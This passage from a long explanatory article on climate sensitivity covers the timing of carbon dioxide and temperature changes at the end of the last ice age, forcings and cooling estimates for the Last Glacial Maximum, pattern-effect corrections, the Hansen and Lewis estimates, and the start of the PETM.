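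They then slid the carbon dioxide record along the temperature record until the two fitted best, and repeated this many thousands of times with different smoothing, start and end dates, and random measurement errors. The average lag was 162 years. After they added the dating uncertainty, the one-standard-deviation range, which should contain the true value about two times in three, ran from a carbon dioxide lead of 56 years to a lag of 381. Doubling the margin would allow a lag of 600 years, so a lag of 800 years is unlikely, but several centuries is still possible. The result is also an average over most of the warming, and the lag could have been longer at the start or the end.

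Parrenin's team looked at the start and end of the warming separately. They returned to Dome C but replaced the compaction model with a measurement of nitrogen isotopes. Gravity concentrates heavy nitrogen towards the bottom of the still air in the snow, so a deeper column leaves more of it in the bubbles. From this the team calculated the depth at which the pores had closed, and therefore how far to shift the air record. The method assumes that wind did not stir the air in the upper layers, although at some sites today it does so to a depth of more than 20 metres. Two independent checks matched the nitrogen result but not the compaction model.

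Midway through, Antarctic warming paused and partly reversed for about 2,000 years, and the rise in carbon dioxide stalled too. The records can therefore be compared at four turning points. Chowdhry Beeman and colleagues compared them again using carbon dioxide measurements from WAIS Divide, a snowier West Antarctic site where the age difference was 500 ± 100 years at the coldest time. Gest, Parrenin and colleagues got somewhat different results in an earlier version of the same study, *Leads and lags between Antarctic temperature and carbon dioxide* (2018). The table gives the number of years by which Antarctic temperature led, with a minus sign where carbon dioxide led.

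| Turning point | Parrenin | Gest and colleagues | Chowdhry Beeman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming begins, about 18,000 years ago | −10 ± 160 | 0, within 210 | 570 (127 to 751) |
| Warming pauses, about 14,400 years ago | 260 ± 130 | 0, within 210 | 50 (−137 to 376) |
| Warming resumes, about 12,800 years ago | −60 ± 120 | −165 ± 116 | −65 (−211 to 117) |
| Warming ends, about 11,500 years ago | 500 ± 90 | 406 ± 200 | 532 (337 to 629) |

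The ranges from Parrenin and from Chowdhry Beeman and colleagues should again contain the true value about two times in three. All three studies find carbon dioxide lagging by roughly 400 to 500 years at the end of the warming. But Parrenin's team pointed out that snow blends air of different ages, which can make a sudden jump in carbon dioxide look late. When they dated the change from the sharp jump itself, the 500-year lag fell to 130 ± 90 years. Chowdhry Beeman and colleagues similarly give a lag of 174 years if carbon dioxide levelled off earlier than their preferred date.

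The estimates disagree most about the start, which matters most to the objection. Gest and colleagues found no clear lag there. The later version of their study, published in 2019 by Chowdhry Beeman and colleagues, used much the same data but added a West Antarctic temperature record to the four East Antarctic ones and revised the analysis. It found a lag of 570 years but could not rule out a simultaneous start at the 95 per cent level. Antarctica probably began to warm first, perhaps by a few centuries, but nobody can yet date the start precisely enough to be sure.

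Carbon dioxide also lagged temperature in the smaller climate swings within the ice age. Bauska and Marcott measured carbon dioxide at 350 depths in the WAIS Divide core for *Abrupt changes in the global carbon cycle during the last glacial period* (2021). Between 65,000 and 25,000 years ago, carbon dioxide followed the Antarctic temperature record by 580 years on average, with a 90 per cent range of 500 to 650. They interpret this lag as roughly the time the deep ocean took to respond.

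The lag in those swings varied widely, and some changes in carbon dioxide did not follow Antarctic temperature. Carbon dioxide rose by about 5 ppm almost immediately when Greenland suddenly warmed, and by up to 10 ppm during some of the northern cold spells. In Bauska and Marcott's simulations, processes in the Southern Hemisphere accounted for about four-fifths of the variation, and processes in the north and the tropics accounted for the rest. Even a well-measured lag therefore combines several processes that act at different speeds.

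### Temperature outside Antarctica

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a few years, so an Antarctic core can provide a global record of the gas, but not of temperature. In *Global warming preceded by increasing carbon dioxide concentrations during the last deglaciation*, Shakun, Clark and colleagues (2012) combined 80 proxy records from around the world and found that global surface temperature generally followed carbon dioxide.

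According to averages cited by Pedro and colleagues, the Southern Hemisphere warmed 620 ± 660 years before carbon dioxide rose, the Northern Hemisphere warmed 720 ± 330 years after, and the world as a whole warmed 460 ± 340 years after. Shakun and colleagues attribute the difference between the hemispheres to a weakening of the Atlantic circulation, which normally carries heat from south to north. The weakening kept heat in the south, so Antarctica warmed ahead of the global average.

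A critic can object that the global average temperature also began to rise before carbon dioxide did. According to Skeptical Science, about 90 per cent of the global warming followed the increase in carbon dioxide, so about a tenth did not. The site dates the first Arctic warming to about 19,000 years ago, whereas Chowdhry Beeman and colleagues date the start of the carbon dioxide rise to about 17,600 years ago. The usual reply is that the orbit and the ocean's redistribution of heat caused the early warming, and carbon dioxide only had to amplify it. This is a good reply, but it limits what the global record shows, since the title of the Shakun paper is true of most of the warming but not of its beginning. The average lag of 460 years cannot settle whether carbon dioxide led at the start, because it describes the whole period.

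Other scientists had doubts about the precision of the result. Lowell Stott, a palaeoclimatologist at the University of Southern California, argued in Scientific American's *What Thawed the Last Ice Age?* that the warming and the rise in carbon dioxide were too close together to tell which came first. The margin of error partly supports him, since it is three-quarters of the global lag. Ed Brook, an ice-core scientist who did not take part in the study, told The Antarctic Sun (*CO2 leads the way*, 2012) that it had few datasets and several possible biases, though he thought the team had examined the biases well.

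Shakun and colleagues used carbon dioxide dates from Dome C, which were too late because of an error in the compaction model. Pedro and colleagues point out that carbon dioxide therefore probably led global temperature by more than 460 years. This answers part of Stott's criticism, but correcting the carbon dioxide dates does not remove the errors in the dates of the temperature records.

### From orbit to ocean to atmosphere

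In the leading account, the thaw began when changes in the Earth's orbit strengthened northern summer sunlight. Northern ice sheets started to melt and poured fresh water into the North Atlantic. Fresh water is lighter than salt water and sinks less easily, so it weakened the circulation that carries heat north. The south warmed, and sea ice around Antarctica retreated.

Deep water in the Southern Ocean had accumulated carbon during the ice age. Stronger or more southerly winds then drew that water to the surface, where it released heat and carbon dioxide. The gas spread around the world within a few years and warmed the north as well as the south. This warming melted more ice and helped release more carbon from the ocean.

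Physical evidence supports the ocean's part in this. Pedro and colleagues describe sediments from near Antarctica in which the remains of silica-shelled organisms became more abundant during both stages of the warming, a sign that more deep water was reaching the surface. Other cores contain traces of old, carbon-rich deep water that dispersed at the same two times. The mix of carbon isotopes in the air also changed then, in the direction expected if this water had released carbon.

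Warm water holds less carbon dioxide, so the ocean releases some as it warms. Popular explanations often compare this to a fizzy drink losing its gas (Skeptical Science uses a can of beer), but the effect seems to have mattered mainly in the later part of the thaw. Chowdhry Beeman and colleagues cite evidence that until about 15,500 years ago, the main cause of the rise in carbon dioxide was a weaker biological pump, the process by which sinking plankton carry carbon into the deep ocean.

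If rising deep water delivered heat and carbon dioxide together, the same change in the ocean could have caused both the Antarctic warming and the rise in carbon dioxide. The warming did not have to cause the rise, and neither had to come much before the other. If the warming did come 500 years earlier, that gap might depend on how fast each effect reached the ice, so it would be weak evidence about whether the gas later warmed the planet.

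This account is incomplete. Stott doubted that the ice-age ocean held enough old carbon, although carbon isotope data published at about the same time supported a Southern Ocean source. Pedro and colleagues wrote in 2012 that scientists did not yet know what first triggered the thaw, and that no simulation reproduced all the observed timings. In one model, shifting winds released 20 to 60 ppm of carbon dioxide, depending on how marine life responded, but the model did not reproduce the warming in Antarctica. The West Antarctic core complicates the account further, because temperature there began to rise with local sunlight around 21,000 years ago, well before the main thaw.

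A 1990 paper by Claude Lorius and colleagues described greenhouse gases as amplifying the weak effect of changes in Earth's orbit more than a decade before ice cores could confirm that carbon dioxide lagged warming, so the idea was not invented to explain the lag away. Skeptical Science, which quotes the paper, claims that it predicted the lag. The quoted passage does not, but a lag is what one would expect if the orbital change came first.

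### How a feedback can count as a forcing

The sensitivity equation treats carbon dioxide as a forcing, even though it was a feedback in this account. This follows from the question the equation is meant to answer, although it can look like a trick to avoid the objection.

Carbon dioxide should count as a feedback in estimates of how much the climate responds to a change in Earth's orbit, since the orbital change set off the rise in the gas. To estimate how much temperature responds to carbon dioxide itself, researchers should take the change in the gas as given, whatever caused it. The second estimate matters for fossil fuels because people now add the carbon dioxide first and the warming follows. Caillon and colleagues made the same distinction in 2003, between an influence from inside the climate system and one from outside it.

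The gas has the same effect on the Earth's energy balance in both cases. Parrenin's team used a standard formula for it, in which C is the concentration in ppm and ln is the natural logarithm:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / 280)

The formula gives a forcing increase of about 2.1 W/m² when carbon dioxide rises from 180 to 265 ppm. Colose, writing on RealClimate, gives the same figure for the increase up to 10,000 years ago. For a doubling, the formula gives 3.7 W/m², slightly less than the more recent estimate of about 4. The formula does not depend on where the gas came from or when it arrived.

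A delay of a few centuries also has little effect on the calculation when researchers compare the coldest part of the ice age with the warm period before industrialization. The two periods are about 20,000 years apart, and each lasted long enough for temperature and carbon dioxide to come close to balance. The total changes in temperature and carbon dioxide between the periods are the same whichever changed first.

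The order of events does not show how much warming the carbon dioxide caused, either. Suppose an orbital change causes the first 1 °C of warming on two planets, and the ocean on each then releases enough carbon dioxide to add 2 W/m², half the forcing from a doubling. If climate sensitivity is 1 °C on one planet and 5 °C on the other, the gas adds 0.5 °C to the first and 2.5 °C to the second. Temperature rises first on both planets, and even a perfect ice core could show the same lag on each.

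Caillon and colleagues pointed out that even with an 800-year lag, carbon dioxide was rising during about 4,200 of the 5,000 years of warming in the thaw they studied. The gas therefore had time to contribute to the warming, but the timing doesn't show how much it contributed. Working that out requires combining the forcing from the gas with an estimate of how strongly the climate responds.

The same caution applies when carbon dioxide comes first. The finding that global temperature followed carbon dioxide fits the idea that the gas drove the warming, but a change in ocean circulation might have released carbon early and warmed the surface later in some other way. Shakun and colleagues also ran climate model simulations, which supported the explanation that carbon dioxide warmed both hemispheres together while the changing ocean circulation moved heat between them.

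Treating a feedback as a forcing carries a different danger from the one in Barton's argument. A calculation that leaves out another forcing credits that forcing's share of the warming to carbon dioxide, as with the forgotten ice sheets in the first invented example. In the extreme case, carbon dioxide could have had no effect on temperature and merely escaped from an ocean that something else had warmed. Dividing the temperature change by the carbon dioxide forcing would still produce a sensitivity, but it would be wrong, and a more exact date for the rise in carbon dioxide would not correct it.

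## The Last Glacial Maximum and the limit it sets on climate sensitivity

The Last Glacial Maximum is the most recent period when the climate stayed far colder than today's and was close to balance. Sherwood and colleagues date it to 23,000 to 19,000 years ago, recent enough for radiocarbon dating, and researchers know more about it than about any earlier ice age. That makes it the best cold climate for the sensitivity equation, provided the list of forcings is complete, because carbon dioxide accounted for only about a quarter of the total forcing.

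### Listing the forcings

The forcing from greenhouse gases is relatively easy to estimate, because laboratories have measured the gases in air trapped in ice. Sherwood and colleagues use ice-age levels of 190 ppm for carbon dioxide, 375 parts per billion (ppb) for methane and 200 ppb for nitrous oxide. In 1850 the levels were 284 ppm, 808 ppb and 273 ppb. The team converts the differences into forcings with standard formulas, then raises the methane forcing by 45 per cent because methane also affects ozone and the water vapour high in the atmosphere.

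Ice sheets were the largest forcing. They reflected sunlight, and they held so much water that sea level fell by well over 100 metres. Published estimates of their effect range from −1.6 to −5.2 W/m². Clouds explain part of the spread, since bright ice reflects little extra sunlight where clouds already cover it. The assumed shape of the ice also matters. Two generations of climate model experiments used different ice-sheet reconstructions, and that alone changed the forcing by about 1 W/m².

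In many places grassland or tundra replaced forest, which made the land brighter. Nobody has yet produced a reliable map of these changes, because well-dated pollen records are too scattered.

The effect of dust is even less certain. Ice-age air contained a lot of dust, but the most detailed records come from polar ice, far from the deserts where dust had most of its effect. Published best estimates of that effect range from very slight warming to cooling of 2 W/m².

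The table gives the values that Sherwood and colleagues settled on, with uncertainties of one standard deviation.

| Forcing | Best estimate (W/m²) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | −2.28 | small |
| Methane | −0.57 | small |
| Nitrous oxide | −0.28 | small |
| Ice sheets and lower sea level | −3.2 | ±0.7 |
| Vegetation | −1.1 | ±0.6 |
| Dust | −1.0 | ±1.0 |
| Total | −8.43 | ±2 |

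The orbit is left out because its effect on the global yearly average was only about 0.1 W/m². The separate errors combine to about ±1.4 W/m², but the team widened the margin to ±2 W/m² because forcings may not simply add up and the published totals vary widely. Some researchers also count other effects, such as the brightness of newly exposed seabed, which would bring the total closer to −10 W/m².

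### Inserting a cooling

Estimates of the global cooling run from about 3 to 7 °C, and Sherwood and colleagues use 5 ± 1 °C. With 4 W/m² for a doubling of carbon dioxide, the equation gives

climate sensitivity = 4 × (−5) / (−8.43) = 2.4 °C

The next table repeats the sum for other coolings, and for a total forcing one standard deviation weaker or stronger than the best estimate.

| Cooling | Forcing −6.43 W/m² | Forcing −8.43 W/m² | Forcing −10.43 W/m² |
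|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 2.5 °C | 1.9 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 5 °C | 3.1 °C | 2.4 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 6 °C | 3.7 °C | 2.8 °C | 2.3 °C |
| 7 °C | 4.4 °C | 3.3 °C | 2.7 °C |

Changing the estimated cooling by one standard deviation in either direction gives a climate sensitivity of 1.9 or 2.8 °C. Doing the same for the forcing gives 1.9 or 3.1 °C. The forcing matters slightly more, especially at the high end, because the calculation divides by it, and decreasing a divisor changes the result more than increasing it by the same amount. Among the individual forcings, dust contributes most to the uncertainty. Setting it to zero gives 2.7 °C, and doubling it gives 2.1 °C.

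The simple sum assumes that feedbacks were as strong in the ice age as they are now. Most of the studies that Sherwood and colleagues reviewed suggest that temperature changes somewhat less for a given forcing in a colder climate, so they adjusted for this state dependence. The simple sum gives a λ of −8.43/5, or about −1.69 W/m² per degree. Their central adjustment reduces its magnitude by 0.25, to −1.44, which raises the sensitivity to 2.8 °C. They then divide by 1.06 to convert to their 150-year measure, which gives 2.6 °C. When they ran the calculation with the full range of every input, the most likely value was 2.5 °C.

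The uncertainty in the allowance for state dependence is as large as the allowance itself. A later correction for where the cooling took place was larger than these adjustments and had the opposite effect.

### How cold the ice age was

In 2011, Schmittner and colleagues published one of the lowest estimates, a sensitivity of 2.3 °C. They based it on an ice-age cooling of about 3 °C, near the mild end of the published range. Sherwood and colleagues' equation would give a sensitivity of only 1.4 °C for that cooling, so the two studies must differ on more than temperature. Schmittner's team compared the proxies with runs of a climate model set to different sensitivities, so their estimate also depended on how that model responded to ice sheets and the other forcings.

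Annan and Hargreaves (2013), in *Temperature changes at the Last Glacial Maximum*, used the same compilation of proxies but combined it with several climate models, and found a colder ice age than Schmittner's team had. They warned that an ice age as mild as the earlier estimate would be difficult to reconcile with climate model simulations, and that the difference between the two analyses needed further investigation.

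In 2020 a team led by Jessica Tierney at the University of Arizona arrived at a much larger cooling than earlier work had. They combined chemical proxies for sea-surface temperature with climate model output using data assimilation, a statistical method for mapping a past climate from scattered evidence. They estimated a global cooling of 6.1 °C (95 per cent range 5.7 to 6.5 °C) and a climate sensitivity of 3.4 °C (range 2.4 to 4.5 °C).

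The larger cooling explains only part of that higher sensitivity. With the total forcing of −8.43 W/m², a cooling of 6.1 °C gives a sensitivity of 2.9 °C. But Tierney's team counted greenhouse gases, ice sheets and dust as forcings, but not vegetation. Without vegetation, the total forcing in the first table is −7.33 W/m² and the sensitivity rises to 3.3 °C, almost their figure.

Annan, Hargreaves and Mauritsen (2022), in *A new global surface temperature reconstruction for the Last Glacial Maximum*, also used data assimilation but found less cooling. Their proxies included land as well as sea temperatures, and their model simulations came from three generations of an international comparison project. A conference summary, *Reconstructing the surface temperature fields of the Last Glacial Maximum* (2022), gives a cooling of 4.5 ± 0.9 °C, well outside the narrow range that Tierney's team published.

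Much of the disagreement comes from the starting map, or prior, which is built from climate model simulations. The proxies are sparse and cluster in the tropics and the Northern Hemisphere, so over large areas a reconstruction stays close to the prior. Tierney's team used a single family of models. If those models make the ice age too cold in places with few proxies, the finished map will probably be too cold there as well. Annan and colleagues used 19 simulations from a variety of models and shifted the whole set to centre it on the available data before adding the proxies in detail. They recommend this step to anyone who is not confident that their models start with little bias.

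Centring the models on the proxies is a sensible precaution, but it cannot show that a cooling of 4.5 °C is right, because if the proxies are too warm, the models will take on the same error. In 2024, Cooper and colleagues judged that newer evidence, including land temperatures and the chemistry of ice from tropical mountains, favoured a cooling of about 6 °C, and they used 6 ± 1 °C for their main result. With Sherwood and colleagues' forcings, the choice between 4.5 and 6.1 °C changes the estimated sensitivity by about 0.75 °C.

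### Why the location of the cooling matters

The equation assumes that every forcing changes the temperature by the same amount per W/m² (Dvorak 2025). This is doubtful for the ice age, because about half the forcing came from ice sheets in particular places, whereas carbon dioxide acts fairly evenly over the whole globe.

The climate's response to ocean cooling depends on where the ocean cools. In the tropical west Pacific, warm water heats the air to a great height. If that water cools, the air high above it also cools and radiates much less heat to space, which limits further cooling. Farther from the equator, a colder sea surface mainly cools the air just above it, which tends to produce more low cloud. The cloud reflects sunlight and adds to the cooling.

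The ice sheets cooled the second kind of place. They were high and bright enough to change the large standing waves in the winds, which made the North Pacific and North Atlantic unusually cold. More low cloud formed there, so the planet cooled more than it would have under the same forcing from carbon dioxide. An estimate that leaves out this effect counts the extra cooling as part of the climate's general sensitivity, so it is too high for a future in which carbon dioxide causes most of the warming.

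Earlier assessments had acknowledged the possibility, but Cooper and colleagues were the first to quantify it, using five atmospheric models. They ran each model with the sea-surface temperatures and sea ice of the last 4,000 years, then with the ice-age pattern, and then with the pattern that long climate simulations produce after carbon dioxide doubles. Everything else, including mountains and land ice, stayed at modern values. Any change in the planet's energy budget therefore came from the change in the sea surface, and dividing that energy change by the temperature change gave λ for each pattern.

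All five models used the same ice-age map, and two also used three others, including those by Tierney's and Annan's teams. In every pairing, the climate was more sensitive to the ice-age pattern than to the carbon dioxide pattern. On average, the modern λ was 0.37 W/m² per degree more negative than the ice-age λ, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The maps differ in the tropics, but they all show strong cooling in the northern oceans, and most of the effect comes from there.

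To check whether this was due to the pattern or the cold, the team also shrank both patterns until the average change in sea-surface temperature was only half a degree, which should remove almost all the influence of a colder climate. With this change, the difference between the patterns was larger. Cold alone seemed to make the climate less sensitive, which is the direction Sherwood and colleagues had assumed, but the effect of the pattern outweighed this in each of the three models tested.

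Annan's reconstruction is a set of possible maps. In one model, a run using the quarter of these maps with the most strongly stabilising feedbacks gave a small effect opposite in sign to the result. Most of the maps in that quarter show large parts of the Southern Ocean as warmer in the ice age than now. Cooper and colleagues consider that unlikely, because sea-surface proxies, deep-ocean temperatures and signs of more Antarctic sea ice all suggest otherwise.

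The dependence on simulated clouds is a weakness that is harder to remove. Low clouds account for much of the correction and much of the disagreement between the models. When given modern sea temperatures, atmosphere models tend to reproduce the observed link between sea temperatures and the energy budget, but nobody can make the same check for ice-age clouds.

### The corrected estimate

For a cooling of 6 °C, the ice-age λ is −8.43/6, or −1.41. The correction changes λ to −1.78, which gives a sensitivity of 4/1.78, or about 2.2 °C. Sherwood and colleagues' adjustment for time lowers this to 2.1 °C. In Cooper and colleagues' full calculation, the most likely sensitivity based on the ice age alone fell from 3.3 to 2.0 °C.

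The correction lowers high estimates of sensitivity much more than low ones, because it subtracts a fixed amount from λ and sensitivity is 4 divided by the size of λ. A sensitivity of 2.4 °C becomes 2.0 °C, while one of 4.8 °C becomes 3.3 °C.

The median is a little above the most likely value because high values remain possible. Cooper and colleagues get a median of 2.4 °C from the ice age evidence alone, with a 90 per cent range of 1.4 to 5.0 °C. They then combine this with Sherwood and colleagues' other evidence, including evidence from the warm Pliocene epoch about 3 million years ago. The table compares the results. The IPCC calls its 90 per cent range "very likely".

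| Assessment | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1 °C | 2.3 to 4.7 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3 °C | 2.0 to 5.0 °C |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2024 | 2.9 °C | 2.1 to 4.1 °C |

The drop from 3.1 to 2.9 °C understates the effect of the correction, because Cooper and colleagues also assumed a colder ice age, which raises the estimate. With the same 6 °C of cooling and no pattern effect, the combined central estimate would have been about 3.4 °C.

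Some of the narrowing depends on a statistical choice. The main calculation treats all values of λ as equally likely at the start, which gives little weight to very high sensitivities. When the team tested the effect of treating all sensitivities from 0 to 20 °C as equally likely instead, the central estimate was 3.1 °C and the range 2.3 to 4.7 °C. That range is narrower than the one from the same kind of test in 2020, which had an upper limit of 5.7 °C, but hardly narrower than the range Sherwood and colleagues got from their own main calculation. The comparison with the IPCC is less exact still, because the IPCC reached its range partly by expert judgement, which nobody can rerun with one input changed.

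### The 2026 revision

Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to the Pliocene in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*. Recent reconstructions put that epoch at around 4 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, about 1 °C warmer than earlier reconstructions did. Taken at face value, this implies a higher sensitivity. But the Pliocene had smaller ice sheets and different vegetation and coastlines, which concentrated the warming in the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean, where feedbacks again amplified the change. The correction to λ was −0.37 W/m² per degree, the same central value as for the ice age, with a wider margin of error.

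With both periods corrected, the combined estimate is 2.8 °C, with a 66 per cent range of 2.4 to 3.4 °C and a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C. Under moderate emissions, the team projects 2.5 °C of warming by the last two decades of this century. Using the new temperatures without the pattern effect would raise the projection to 2.7 °C and the upper end of its 90 per cent range from 3.2 to 3.5 °C.

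The two corrections are not independent, because they rely on the same atmosphere models and partly on the same reconstruction methods. When Cooper and colleagues allowed for this, the final range changed by less than 0.1 °C. Their test covers errors that the two corrections tend to share, but it would not reveal a fault in how all five models simulate low cloud.

The Pliocene estimate also depends on the carbon dioxide level, which the team took to be 375 ± 25 ppm. Measurements of the Allan Hills ice, published two months later, suggest less than 300 ppm for at least the end of the Pliocene, though they may not apply to the warm interval itself. With central values for everything else, the team's equation gives a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C at 375 ppm and about 4.2 °C at 300 ppm. The ice-age calculation avoids this problem because nobody seriously disputes the carbon dioxide level 21,000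 years ago.

### Hansen's higher estimate and Lewis's lower one

James Hansen, a former director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, has long argued that official assessments put climate sensitivity too low. *Global warming in the pipeline*, a 2023 paper by Hansen, Russell and colleagues, uses the temperature change between ice age and warm interval to estimate sensitivity at 1.2 °C per W/m², or 4.8 ± 1.2 °C for a doubling of CO₂. The paper also estimates that today's greenhouse gases would eventually cause 10 °C of warming, but that figure includes the full effect of ice sheets and other slow feedbacks, which the sensitivity estimate leaves out.

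Such a high number depends partly on assuming a colder ice age and partly on how studies treat dust and vegetation. Sherwood and colleagues count them as forcings. According to Cooper and colleagues, Hansen's method in effect treats them as feedbacks that would work the same way in a warming world, which removes them from the total forcing that the cooling is divided by. Without dust and vegetation, that total is −6.33 W/m², and a cooling of 7 °C gives a sensitivity of 4.4 °C. If the ice sheets also contributed only −2.6 W/m², at the weak end of one set of model results, the sensitivity is 4.9 °C. Each of these values has some support in the literature, but getting near 5 °C takes several of them together.

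The forcing from ice-age dust and vegetation seems to belong in the denominator, even if its size is very uncertain. The ice-age planet had vast dry plains and huge ice sheets, and warming from today's climate will not produce the opposite changes. The IPCC's central estimate for the combined modern feedback from vegetation, dust and similar changes is also almost exactly zero. There is still a case for counting dust as a feedback, since dust and vegetation respond to climate within decades, and Cooper and colleagues admit that the IPCC never explained how to handle the ice age's unusual dust and plant cover.

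The main reply to Hansen is the pattern effect. The central correction for it lowers his estimate from 4.8 °C to 3.3 °C. A correction one standard deviation weaker would give 4.1 °C, and one standard deviation stronger would give 2.8 °C. This removes most of the conflict with other estimates, provided the atmosphere models simulate clouds roughly correctly.

Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. He reworked Sherwood and colleagues' assessment with a different statistical method and some different inputs, and estimated a sensitivity of about 2.2 °C. The ice age is only one of several lines of evidence behind his estimate, but the ice-age calculation does not rule it out. With Sherwood and colleagues' total forcing, a sensitivity of 2.2 °C implies a cooling of 4.6 °C, almost exactly what Annan and colleagues found. With the pattern correction, even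 a cooling of 6 °C gives about the same sensitivity.

The case against a value as low as Lewis's has to rest mainly on the other evidence, from the warming so far and from clouds and other feedback processes. Cooper and colleagues' combined ranges from 2024 and 2026 both start at 2.1 °C, so Lewis's 2.2 °C is only just inside them. Their revisions lowered the upper end of the earlier assessments' ranges and barely changed the lower end.

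Hansen and Lewis therefore differ from the mainstream estimates for different reasons. Lowering Hansen's figure requires accepting the pattern effect or a larger forcing, while raising Lewis's requires showing that the feedback and historical evidence supports a higher value than he allows. Better estimates of ice-age temperatures would help resolve the disagreement with Hansen more than the one with Lewis.

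### Why very high values are harder to defend

The historical record does little to rule out high sensitivities because its total forcing might be close to zero. The ice-age total can't be that small, because greenhouse gases alone contributed about −3.1 W/m², a figure known quite precisely from air trapped in ice, and the ice sheets, vegetation and dust almost certainly added to the cooling.

If ice sheets, dust and vegetation added no forcing, a cooling of 5 °C would give a sensitivity of 6.4 °C. Including the ice sheets at the weakest published value, −1.6 W/m², but still leaving out dust and vegetation, gives 4.2 °C for a cooling of 5 °C and 5.1 °C for a cooling of 6 °C. These assumptions are deliberately biased toward high sensitivity, and the figures do not include any pattern correction.

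The same reasoning works equally well against high values of climate sensitivity. If sensitivity were 6 °C, a forcing of −8.43 W/m² should have cooled the planet by 12.6 °C, far more than any reconstruction shows. Sherwood and colleagues say that a sensitivity this high could fit the evidence if the planet cooled by about 7 °C and carbon dioxide caused 4 °C of that, which would mean that the ice sheets and everything else had less than half their estimated effect. The fit would also be easier if feedbacks depended strongly on temperature. The pattern effect makes such a weak ice-sheet effect harder to believe, since it suggests that the ice sheets had more effect per W/m² than carbon dioxide did.

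Before that correction, the ice age evidence was useful but did not settle much by itself. In Sherwood and colleagues' calculation, it alone made a sensitivity of 6 °C about a third as likely as the best-fitting value. The assessment could call high values unlikely because the feedback evidence also counted against them, and the two lines of evidence together are much stronger than either one.

In *Snowball Earth transitions from Last Glacial Maximum conditions*, Renoult, Sagoo and colleagues (2026) try to set an upper limit on climate sensitivity without using temperature proxies. Spreading sea ice causes more cooling and so more ice, and past some point this continues until the planet freezes over entirely. The more sensitive the climate, the closer the ice-age Earth should have been to that point. It did not freeze over, which limits how sensitive the climate can be. The limit still depends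 on how well climate models simulate sea ice in conditions that nobody has observed.

The same reasoning sets a lower limit on sensitivity. If sensitivity were only 1 °C and the cooling only 3 °C, greenhouse gases would explain less than 1 °C of the cooling. Sherwood and colleagues calculate that the ice sheets would then have needed a forcing of around −8 W/m², at least twice the usual estimates. But ice-age evidence is not good at distinguishing between sensitivities from roughly 1.5 to 4 °C. Every value in the middle two rows of the cooling table, from 1.9 to 3.7 °C, comes from inputs within one standard deviation of some researchers' best estimate.

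The ice age evidence alone gives a median of 2.4 °C, and the other lines of evidence raise the central figure to 2.8 or 2.9 °C.

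## The Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum and warming from a natural carbon release

About 56 million years ago, at the boundary between the Paleocene and Eocene epochs, several trillion tonnes of carbon entered the air and the ocean, and the world warmed by 5 to 6 °C. The main release lasted a few thousand years, and the climate then took well over 100,000 years to recover. Geologists call the event the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, or PETM.

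The glacial cycles of the last 800,000 years include no climate much warmer than today's, so they provide little evidence of how a hot planet responds to carbon dioxide. The planet was already hot when the PETM began. Tierney, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial patterns of climate change across the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, estimate that the global average temperature just before the event was 28.5 °C, compared with roughly 15 °C now. Ice sheets were the largest forcing in the ice-age calculation and among the least certain, but the poles had none at the time of the PETM, so this calculation doesn't need to include them. The sensitivity therefore depends almost entirely on the warming and the rise in carbon dioxide, and the rise in carbon dioxide is much harder to estimate.

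### What the sediments contain

*Earth system feedback statistically extracted from the Indian Ocean deep-sea sediments* reports that sediments from around the world show rapid warming, a fall in the share of carbon-13, and the dissolving of carbonate on the deep-sea floor, all at the same time.

Plant remains, and the methane that forms from them, contain relatively little carbon-13. Geologists express the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 in parts per thousand (‰) above or below a standard. At the PETM, this value fell by about 3.5‰ for the ocean and atmosphere as a whole. Together they hold tens of trillions of tonnes of carbon, so it took an enormous addition of carbon low in carbon-13 to lower their average that much.

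Much of that carbon dissolved in the sea and made it more acidic. Mud on the deep-sea floor normally contains many carbonate shells, but the acidified water dissolved them and left a band of red clay that is easy to see in a drilled core. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Millennial-scale changes in marine lithofacies during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum* that the effect was strongest in the Atlantic.

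Researchers estimate temperature and acidity mostly from the shells of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures. The oxygen isotopes in a shell and its ratio of magnesium to calcium both vary with water temperature, and its boron isotopes vary with acidity. Penn State's *Ancient Climate Events* describes a core drilled off Antarctica in which the oxygen and carbon isotope values drop together about 170 metres below the sea floor, both in species that lived near the surface and in those that lived on the bottom. Many of the bottom-dwelling species disappear at the same depth, as part of the largest deep-sea extinction in 93 million years.

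New carbonate can grow on old shells after burial and dilute their original signal. Kozdon, Kelly and Valley, in *Diagenetic Attenuation of Carbon Isotope Excursion Recorded by Planktic Foraminifers*, measured tiny spots inside individual shells to avoid this problem and found that the carbon shift in surface water was at least 4.6‰.

### Carbon first, then warming

At the PETM, the carbon release seems to have preceded the warming, whereas at the end of the last ice age Antarctica probably began to warm before carbon dioxide rose. A warming ocean can release carbon dioxide, but doing so makes the water less able to dissolve carbonate. During the PETM, carbonate dissolved across whole ocean basins, so the carbon must have come from somewhere other than the seawater.

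The detailed order of events is less simple. Babila, Penman and colleagues (2022), in *Surface ocean warming and acidification driven by rapid carbon release*, found a smaller episode of warming and acidification before the main isotope shift. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Millennial-timescale thermogenic CO2 release preceding the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum*, attribute such an episode to magma that heated carbon-rich sediments. The first release may therefore have caused some warming that helped set off the larger release. If so, part of the PETM's carbon release was a feedback, but researchers can still treat it as a forcing when they estimate climate sensitivity, as with the ice ages.

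### Warming per doubling

Tierney's team compared the PETM with the climate just before it instead of with the modern one. The continents and the brightness of the Sun were practically the same before and during the event, so neither needs a correction. The team also assumed that carbon dioxide was the only forcing. Since each doubling adds about the same forcing, the sensitivity equation then reduces to

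climate sensitivity = (warming) / (number of doublings of carbon dioxide)

The team estimated the warming using data assimilation, as Tierney had for the Last Glacial Maximum. They combined 68 proxy averages from 27 places with 72 simulated climates, run with carbon dioxide at 3 to 11 times the pre-industrial level. They found a warming of 5.6 °C, with a 95 per cent range of 5.4 to 5.9 °C.

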